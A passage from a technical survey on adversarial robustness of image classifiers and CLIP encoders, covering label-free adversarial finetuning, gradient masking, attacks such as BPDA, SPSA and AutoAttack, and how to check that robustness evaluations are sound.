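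Changing a letter can also change the meaning. Turning "horse" into "house" gives a correct sentence about something else, and training the encoder to treat the two sentences alike would damage it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore forbid changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy on clean pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, because the class names go through the same text encoder.

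The table shows all four combinations of original and robust encoders for the large CLIP model. The text task is to sort news articles by topic, with Charmer changing one character. The image task is ImageNet under AutoAttack's first two attacks at 2/255.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet: clean | Attacked | News: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
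| FARE | original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The two encoders were trained separately but still work together, because each learned to stay close to its original and the originals share an embedding space. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that change the image and the text together, which could do more damage than changing either alone.

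Training on one random character change per sentence, with no search, gave about half of LEAF's gain in robustness on the news task. After FARE training, a larger image encoder, ViT-H/14, had a clean accuracy of 76.8% on ImageNet, down from 77.2%, and an accuracy of 48.4% under the attacks at 2/255.

### Captions as targets

Two methods from 2026 give text a larger role again. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that adversarial finetuning should resemble CLIP's original training as closely as possible. Their method, AdvFLYP, finetunes CLIP on a million captioned images from the web. PGD alters all the images in a batch together to make them hard to match with their captions. A contrastive loss then trains the image encoder to match the altered images with their captions, while the text encoder stays frozen.

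Web captions are often inaccurate, and matching attacked images to them can distort the embeddings. Xing and colleagues therefore add two terms. The first, the feature term, keeps an attacked image's embedding close to both the current encoder's embedding of the clean image and the original encoder's embedding of the attacked image. The second applies the KL divergence to the images' similarities with the captions in the batch. They finetuned the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder at radius 1/255 and tested it on 14 datasets with AutoAttack at the same radius.

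| Finetuning | Training data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| FARE | ImageNet images | 59.45% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet images and labels | 51.35% | 32.17% |
| AdvFLYP | web images and captions | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP with feature term | web images and captions | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| AdvFLYP with both terms | web images and captions | 55.84% | 37.74% |

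AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both measures. The feature term, which resembles FARE's loss, adds three points of clean accuracy but hardly changes robustness. Matching the encoder's own outputs therefore helps even when captions supply the main target.

FARE's poor robustness in this table is surprising. When Schlarmann and colleagues finetuned the same type of encoder at 1/255, FARE reached 38.0% and TeCoA 38.2% on their 13 datasets under AutoAttack's first two attacks at that radius. The choice of datasets cannot explain much of the gap, because TeCoA's score differs far less between the two papers. The training attack might explain more of it, since Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps and Xing and colleagues used two, which may be too few for a loss whose gradient starts at zero.

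The comparison changes the images as well as the loss. Xing and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by having another model caption ImageNet, then finetuning on the captioned images with the contrastive loss. The resulting model was more robust than earlier methods but less robust than AdvFLYP, so both the captions and the web images seem to help. FARE could use the same web images, since it needs no captions.

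The other 2026 method, SAFT, deals with the sentences used to build the training attack. An attack may lower an image's cosine similarity to a simple sentence such as "a photo of a horse" but fail when the classifier uses a richer description, perhaps one mentioning the mane and hooves. Training on such images may give less protection than it appears to. FARE's attack doesn't use sentences, and its bound on cosine similarity holds for any sentence, though only as far as finetuning keeps the distance small.

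TeCoA, AdvFLYP and SAFT use text supervision for the image encoder, while FARE uses none. Sim-CLIP is also meant to use none, though there is doubt about its attack. LEAF trains on sentences but needs no labels or matching images. All six start from CLIP, which learned from captions. Of the encoders here, only the robust DINO ones were trained entirely without labels or text.

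## Why does a weak attack overestimate robustness?

When an attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists, the test counts the image as correctly classified. Each miss raises the measured robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust. In 2018, two studies retested published defences with stronger attacks and found that most of the defences had scored well because of such misses. Attacks still fail for the same reasons today.

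### Obscurity

A paper on a new defence usually reports the loss under an attack that its authors chose. If the attack $g$ turns an image $x$ into $g(x)$, the measured risk is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta, g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(y, f_\theta(g(x)))$$

In their 2018 paper, Uesato and colleagues describe this as a surrogate for the adversarial risk. A researcher who keeps whichever design scores best is minimising the surrogate, and so is a training algorithm that uses the same attack. One way to lower it is to have fewer adversarial examples. Another is to have just as many, but in places where the attack doesn't find them. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and the measured risk the network's obscurity to that attack:

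$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, g) = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\theta) - \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta, g)$$

As long as the attack stays within the allowed radius, the measured risk can't exceed the true adversarial risk, so obscurity (the true risk minus the measured risk) can't be negative. Its size is unknown because calculating it requires the true adversarial risk, which the test was meant to estimate.

A stronger attack gives a lower bound on how much a weaker one overestimates robustness. If a network's accuracy is 75% under the weaker attack and 10% under the stronger one, its true robust accuracy is at most 10%, so its obscurity to the weaker attack is between 65 and 75 percentage points. The measured difference of 65 points is the overestimation gap.

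Uesato and colleagues argue that one can often predict high obscurity before running any test by asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the network had them.

### A one-dimensional example

An invented example shows how an attack can fail on a very simple function. Suppose the attacker can change a single number by an amount δ between −1 and 1. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin is an error. Let the margin be

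$$m(\delta) = 0.5 + 0.1\,\delta - 4\max(0,\ \delta - 0.5)$$

It is 0.5 at the unchanged input and rises slowly to 0.55 at δ = 0.5. It then falls steeply, crosses zero near δ = 0.64 and reaches −1.4 at δ = 1. Adversarial examples fill about 18% of the allowed range.

FGSM computes the slope at zero, which is 0.1, and takes a full step in the direction that lowers the margin. It ends at δ = −1, where the margin is 0.4, which is still positive, so the test counts the defence as successful. PGD from the same starting point also ends at −1, however many steps it takes.

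Starting PGD at a random point helps it find the error. With small steps, PGD follows the steep slope down to δ = 1 and finds the error if it starts to the right of 0.5, but moves to −1 if it starts to the left. A uniformly random start therefore finds the error with probability 0.25, and ten independent starts find it at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%.

If every image in a test set had this margin, the true robust accuracy would be 0%, but the measured accuracy would be 100% with FGSM, about 75% with PGD from one random start, and about 6% with PGD from ten random starts.

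This is an example of gradient masking, because the gradient at the unchanged input is correct but points away from the only adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits this example, where FGSM always fails and PGD with a random start fails only some of the time.

### Training that makes the attack weaker

Adversarial training can itself produce a loss that curves sharply around each image and misdirects the attack. The training loss depends only on the images that the training attack produces, so misdirecting that attack can lower the loss as much as real robustness can. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that this had happened to ImageNet classifiers trained with a one-step attack.

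The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached on an ordinary network, Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network's gradients were longer on average, at 0.17 against 0.10 for the ordinary network, but they pointed in less useful directions.

With ε = 16/256, the adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of test images when the one-step attack used the network's own gradients. It misclassified 36.3% when the attack used the gradients of a different, undefended network. An attacker with full access did worse than one without it, which suggests that the network's own gradients were misleading.

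Training with more steps reduces this problem but may not remove it. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES sometimes produces networks with jagged loss surfaces, whose accuracy under 10-step PGD overestimates their robustness. This matters for training with few labels because robust self-training uses the TRADES loss, and UAT-OT uses a similar one.

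### Too few steps or starts

A sound attack can also fail because it stops too early. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) retested two defences that take little compute and don't use adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores, or logits, to pairs of unmodified images. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

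The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first column uses the usual settings for MNIST.

| Training | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | PGD, 200 larger steps, 1 start | PGD, 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

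For the two defences that need little compute, better step settings account for about half of the fall and restarts for the other half. On some images, PGD found an adversarial example only from a lucky starting point, as in the one-dimensional example. The measured robustness of adversarial training also fell, by seven points, so a weak attack also overestimates the robustness of a defence that works, though by much less.

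### A loss that does not lead to the mistake

A gradient attack changes an image to increase a loss, so it works only if a higher loss brings the image closer to being misclassified. The KL divergence that some label-free methods use in training is an imperfect loss for this purpose, because it also rises when the network becomes more confident in its original answer. Cross-entropy is imperfect too, because its gradient shrinks when the network is very confident.

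Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by $z$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $z$ has size $1/(1+e^z)$. This is 0.27 when $z = 1$, 0.007 when $z = 5$, and about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ when $z = 100$, which a computer may round to zero.

Defensive distillation produced very large leads as a side effect. During training, it divided the network's scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities, but it skipped this division during testing. The network learned much larger scores to fit the training data despite the division. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the total size of the scores for an MNIST image averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

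The defence trained a network with its scores divided by 100, then removed the division at test time, which left the scores very large. An existing attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible then reached its chosen wrong class on only 0.45% of attempts. It used the gradients of the raw scores and misjudged which scores mattered when they were that large, while using the probabilities instead made the gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner restored the division inside the attack and made some minor changes, after which it succeeded on 96.4% of images. Dividing every score by 100 never changes which one is highest, so the defence had only made the adversarial examples harder to find.

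Many attacks now use the margin between scores instead of cross-entropy, because scores change more evenly than probabilities. Attacks that still use cross-entropy can overestimate robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that read marks on ballots and found that one kept 16% accuracy under a PGD-like attack with cross-entropy at ε = 255/255. At that radius the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so the accuracy should be 0%.

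An attack's loss can also leave out part of the defence. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that rejects images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it detected 99.7% of PGD's adversarial examples while rejecting only 1% of normal images. When PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable under the generative model, the detector detected none of them.

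### Components that block or blur the gradient

Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel can flip a digit, but an even smaller one usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network to get its output, but substitutes a smooth function for the blocked component when it computes the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the substitute is a ramp in place of each sudden jump. For a component $h$ that only cleans up the image, so that $h(x) \approx x$, the attack can treat the derivative of $h$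 as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = h(x)}$$

The approximate gradients are less accurate, so the attack may need more steps, but they are often good enough.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% using BPDA. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They explain that the network with the encoding had been trained against a weaker attack.

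An attack can also fail because the network changes at random each time it runs. A single gradient describes one version of the network, and the next version may classify the altered image correctly. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradients from several runs at each step. One defence switched off neurons at random, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

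Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. PixelDefend, a defence from 2017, uses a generative model to adjust each image before classification, and computing a gradient through all the adjustments is impractical. More recent defences use diffusion models for the same purpose. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work showing that tests of these defences used incorrect gradients.

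A network can mask gradients even if it has no suspicious component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks.

### Attacks built on another network

When a defended network has no usable gradient, testers often build adversarial examples on the undefended version and try them on the defended one. If the examples work, the defence is weak, but their failure is little evidence of robustness because the two networks may make different mistakes. Running the attack for more steps doesn't solve this problem, since even the worst possible image for the undefended network may be harmless to the defended one.

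The clearest example is the high-level guided denoiser, which cleans each image with a neural network before classification. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 when the attack used only the undefended classifier. But the denoiser is differentiable, so PGD can attack it and the classifier together, and this reduced accuracy to 0%.

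### SPSA: estimating gradients from outputs

For defences without a usable gradient, Uesato and colleagues turned to simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. It needs only the network's outputs. Let $J$ be the margin, which the attack tries to lower. At each step, SPSA picks a random vector $v$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, moves the whole image a distance $c$ along it in both directions, and compares the results:

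$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x + c\,v) - J(x - c\,v)}{2c\,v_i}$$

Two evaluations of the network thus give an estimate for every pixel value at once. If $J$ is roughly linear over the distance $c$, the estimate equals

$$\hat g_i \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_j}\, v_i v_j$$

The first term is the correct gradient. The second is noise from the other pixels. This noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it shrinks when SPSA averages the estimates from many random vectors. The attack then takes a step and projects the image back into the ball, as PGD does.

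Because $c$ is a finite distance, SPSA can also detect changes that the exact gradient misses. In the one-dimensional example, an attack that starts at zero with $c$ = 0.6 measures a margin of 0.16 on the right and 0.44 on the left. The estimated slope is therefore −0.23, and the attack moves right, towards the error. With $c$ = 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.1, equal to the exact slope, so the attack moves left and fails.

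SPSA takes far more computation than PGD. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 8,192 and up to 100 steps, which can require more than 800,000 evaluations per image. Smaller batches make it a weak attack. An undefended ImageNet network's accuracy under SPSA at 2/255 was 29% with batches of 256 and 0% with batches of 8,192.

SPSA can also get stuck. In Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a single run of SPSA left clean logit pairing with 44.8% accuracy and logit squeezing with 54.1%, while PGD with many restarts left about 5%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune, and that attacks of this type do poorly against randomised networks. Finding adversarial examples with SPSA that PGD misses is strong evidence of gradient masking, but masking is still possible if SPSA finds none.

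### What the 2018 retests found

Uesato and colleagues chose a stronger attack for each defence based on what they thought had blocked the earlier one. They reran the earlier attacks themselves, so their accuracies under those attacks differ somewhat from those in the original papers.

| Defence | Dataset and radius | Earlier attack | Stronger attack | Method of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
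| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% | gradient steps on the average loss |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | about 47% | PGD and SPSA, counting an error found by either |

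The earlier attack on each of the first four defences used a substitute network. For random resizing and padding, the substitute averaged over 21 fixed patterns, and the resulting images may have fooled the network under those patterns but not under others. The stronger attack sampled new patterns as it ran. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, but SPSA was so slow against PixelDefend that Uesato and colleagues tried only 100. They note that a search using more computation might have found more errors.

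Adversarial training was the only one of the five defenses whose accuracy held up. Uesato and colleagues had not expected PGD to overestimate its robustness, but they checked because training with a one-step attack was known to cause masking. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA alone and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence against severe masking, though both attacks could have missed the same examples.

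Most of the label-free methods in the earlier sections are forms of adversarial training and contain none of the blocking components above, so a collapse from 75% to zero is unlikely. An overestimate of several points is much more plausible, and many of the differences between those methods are no larger than that.

### How common the problem was

Athalye and colleagues give a better idea of how common masking was, because they examined a defined set of papers instead of picking examples. They took the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. This left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only to resist black-box attacks. They attacked each of the nine within the limits its own paper had set.

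Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Such gradients can be shattered (missing or incorrect, as with thermometer encoding), stochastic (random), or vanishing or exploding. Athalye and colleagues' attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

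"Completely" applies to each defence on its own. Some papers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and those combinations kept some robustness. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015, close to the 16% its developers had claimed.

Both 2018 studies cover PixelDefend and random resizing. Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with BPDA, almost the same result as Uesato and colleagues got with SPSA. Because the two attacks work so differently, the low accuracy is unlikely to come from a mistake in one of them. However, the figure of seven out of nine comes from one conference in one year, so it doesn't estimate how often masking occurs today.

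Athalye and colleagues also list results that should not occur if an attack works properly:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

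In the one-dimensional example, a random point is an adversarial example 18% of the time, but PGD started from zero never finds one. The thermometer encoding paper reported one of these signs of a weak attack, since transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

### A recent case

The problem persisted after 2018. A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Its developers had tested it with AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the official code and improved the attack one part at a time. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

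| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version with simple averaging, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

Replacing the defence's rule for combining predictions, which masked the gradient, with a simple average strengthened the attack more than any other single change. Adversarial examples made on this substitute transferred well to the real network because the two differed only in that rule.

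They also ran a test that comes close to answering Uesato and colleagues' question of whether an attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. They replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found one for only 60% of the images.

The first version of their own evaluation underestimated robustness. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured the allowed change from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. The final changes were up to ten times too large, so the measured accuracy was too low. The defence's developer found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one tests them against the original defence and data.

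## What makes an attack strong enough to trust the result?

A robustness score is trustworthy if the attack would probably have found any adversarial examples that existed. Testers usually start with a strong general-purpose attack such as MultiTargeted or AutoAttack. These work well on networks from ordinary adversarial training, including those from most of the label-free methods above. A defence with unusual components needs an attack designed against it. Every attack also needs checking, because a failed search produces the same score as a robust network.

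### MultiTargeted: one search for every wrong class

PGD usually pushes an image away from its correct class without targeting a particular wrong class. The gradient tends to lead towards whichever wrong class scores highest at the start, but another may be easier to reach. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "frog". If changes within the radius can raise the "dog" score by only 0.8 relative to "cat", but the "frog" score by 3.5, an attack that targets "dog" fails and one that targets "frog" succeeds.

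MultiTargeted, the attack that Uesato and colleagues used in 2019, therefore runs a separate PGD search for each wrong class $t$. With $z_k$ for the network's score for class $k$ and $y$ for the correct class, each search maximises

$$z_t(x') - z_y(x')$$

A positive margin means that the network scores $t$ higher than the correct class and so misclassifies the image. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of this margin does not shrink when the network is very confident. The test counts an image as correctly classified only if every search fails.

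Uesato and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 random restarts. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, so their attack takes 36,000 gradient steps per image if every wrong class gets all 20 restarts, compared with 20 steps for PGD-20. On the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, the extra steps lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 44.5%.

### AutoAttack's automatic step size

AutoAttack lowers that network's accuracy to 44.0% with far fewer gradient steps, and the tester has no settings to choose. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and they began by improving PGD.

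PGD's fixed step size is a weakness. Large steps cross the ball quickly but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while small steps may never leave the first hill they climb. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss also levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, so a large number of steps does not by itself make an attack strong. Their version, APGD (automatic PGD), adjusts the step size as it runs:

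1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range.
2. At each step, move along the sign of the gradient and project back into the ball, as in PGD. Then combine three quarters of this move with a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
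4. After each halving, return to the best image found so far and continue from it.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD therefore explores the ball early in the run and refines the best image later. A longer run has a longer exploration phase, so the user only has to choose the number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of the networks. Most of the exceptions had gradient masking, and PGD did best on those with an extreme step size of 2ε.

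### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

Very large scores can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as happened in defensive distillation, even though rescaling the scores doesn't change the network's predictions.

Croce and Hein showed that large scores can weaken an attack. On a published CIFAR-10 network with large scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD with cross-entropy rarely succeeded. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack made the gradients usable again and gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

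Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), in which $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

For three classes with scores of 8, 5 and 2, the first being correct, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. For scores of 800, 500 and 200, it is −300/600, which is also −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, since the top and bottom of the fraction are both differences. Rescaling the scores therefore changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the image.

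The plain margin grows with the scores, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so this causes trouble only at extreme scales. DLR's denominator also favours images on which the runner-up catches up with the correct class while the third class stays behind. On individual networks, attacks using the plain margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

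The table gives average accuracy over the 43 networks. The middle column is for the version of PGD that most often did best, which uses momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers average robust accuracy by more than four points, while setting the step size automatically lowers it by one or two. So a test with hundreds of PGD steps on cross-entropy may be weaker than a shorter test with a better loss.

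For a search aimed at a particular class $t$, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \frac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator includes the fourth-highest score because, with the original denominator, the fraction would equal exactly −1 for any correctly classified image on which the target ranked third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### Four attacks and one verdict per image

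AutoAttack combines two forms of APGD with two older attacks that search differently.

| Component | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | raises the loss without aiming at a class | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 100 steps for each |
| FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 100 steps for each |
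| Square Attack | tries random changes and keeps those that help | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, the nine classes include every wrong class, so the second component closely resembles MultiTargeted. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current image and uses the gradient to find the shortest way across. Square Attack uses only the network's scores, so a missing or misleading gradient does not affect it.

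AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting accuracy under the most successful attack. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 50% under the per-image rule. Carlini and colleagues recommend this rule for any test that uses several attacks, partly because it prevents claims that one defence is better against attack A and another against attack B.

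Four CIFAR-10 networks show why the mixture helps. The first is from Mądry and colleagues. The second is a UAT network that Uesato and colleagues trained with all the labels plus web images. The other two use defences published in 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. The radius is 8/255, except in the last row, where it is a nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
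|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| UAT | 86.46% | 60.17% | 56.27% | 56.81% | 66.37% | 56.03% | 56.30% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

With the cross-entropy attack alone, Pang and colleagues' network would have looked like the most robust of the four, at 89%, but its true robust accuracy is zero. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best, which is a sign of gradient masking. On the two adversarially trained networks, the other three attacks agreed to within a few points. Square Attack was clearly weaker, as expected where gradients are useful.

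The published UAT figure came from MultiTargeted, and AutoAttack lowered it by only 0.27 points, or 27 of the 10,000 test images. Such close results from two strong attacks make a large overestimate less likely, but both rely heavily on gradients of the same scores and could miss the same adversarial examples.

### What happened to published results

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same image. They used the original weights where they could get them and retrained the rest with the developers' code. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8.

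The exception was a network with a published accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its developers had tested it with a version of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which took far more computation than AutoAttack and was at least as thorough.

The drops also changed the ranking. One 2019 defence had a published accuracy of 66.9%, almost 20 points above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack its accuracy fell to 26.9%, while their network's was 44.0%. Several other defences presented as improvements on standard adversarial training also turned out to be less robust than it.

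For networks that include randomness, Croce and Hein modified their attack by averaging 20 gradients at each APGD step and leaving out FAB. They omitted FAB because it stops right at the decision boundary, where a small random variation can reverse the misclassification. In all nine tests of such networks, accuracy was lower than published, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 points.

These networks come only from developers who shared their weights or code, so they are not a random sample of defences. Some developers did not reply to the request, and withheld models may be better or worse. Among the networks tested, developers' own tests overestimated robustness almost every time, usually by a few points and sometimes by enough to make a broken defence look like the best one available.

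RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies the same attack at the same radius to every model in a category, so their results can be compared. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences and listed both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy for each. The second figure matters because a later attack may reduce accuracy further than AutoAttack did, and the lower result is then the better estimate.

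### Why a fixed set of attacks can still fail

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, but Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 11.3% with an attack designed for that defence.

Three of AutoAttack's four components need useful gradients. If a defence blocks those gradients, only Square Attack remains, and its 5,000 random trials may be too few. AutoAttack's settings are also fixed at values that worked on defences known in 2020. Those values can work poorly on a later defence that has a new kind of component, even if its developers never meant to hinder the attack.

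Once every paper reports AutoAttack results, developers who keep whichever design scores best may be selecting designs whose weaknesses AutoAttack misses, rather than robust ones. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* uses an automated search to find better combinations of attacks, but it builds them from AutoAttack's own components, so this only partly solves the problem.

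An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence being tested. The tester asks why existing attacks might fail on that defence and changes the attack accordingly, for example by choosing a different loss, approximating a blocked gradient or averaging over randomness. The attack must cover the entire system, including any step that cleans or rejects images. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of a paper on a new defence and see very little value in tests without them.

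They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. It isn't reasonable to assume that the whole defence will stay secret, but a defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can find the vector by subtraction.

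Even developers who try adaptive attacks often stop too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences that had been published at leading machine-learning conferences and already tested with adaptive attacks. They designed attacks based on how each defence worked and defeated all 13, though no single strategy was enough for every defence. They had picked the 13 to illustrate how to build adaptive attacks, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences would fail. But it shows that a paper can report an adaptive attack without having tested its defence thoroughly.

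The same caution applies to defences for language models. Stopping a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who designs new ones to break it.

### Checking that the attack worked

An evaluation can also test the attack itself. The table gives the most useful checks from Carlini and colleagues, with what each result means.

| Check | If the network fails it | If the network passes it |
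|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy falls, so the first attack stopped too early | More steps are unlikely to help, but the search may be stuck |
| Increase the radius | Accuracy rises, or never reaches zero, so the attack is faulty | The attack can find errors, though perhaps not those at the original radius |
| Add an attack without gradients | It fools images that the gradient attack could not, which suggests masking | Severe masking is less likely, but the second attack may be weak too |
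| Restart from other random points | New starts find new errors, so the result depended on luck | The starts agree, but the same loss may mislead all of them |
| Attack a network known to be weak | The attack fails there too, so its failure elsewhere means nothing | The attack works in principle, though perhaps not on this defence |

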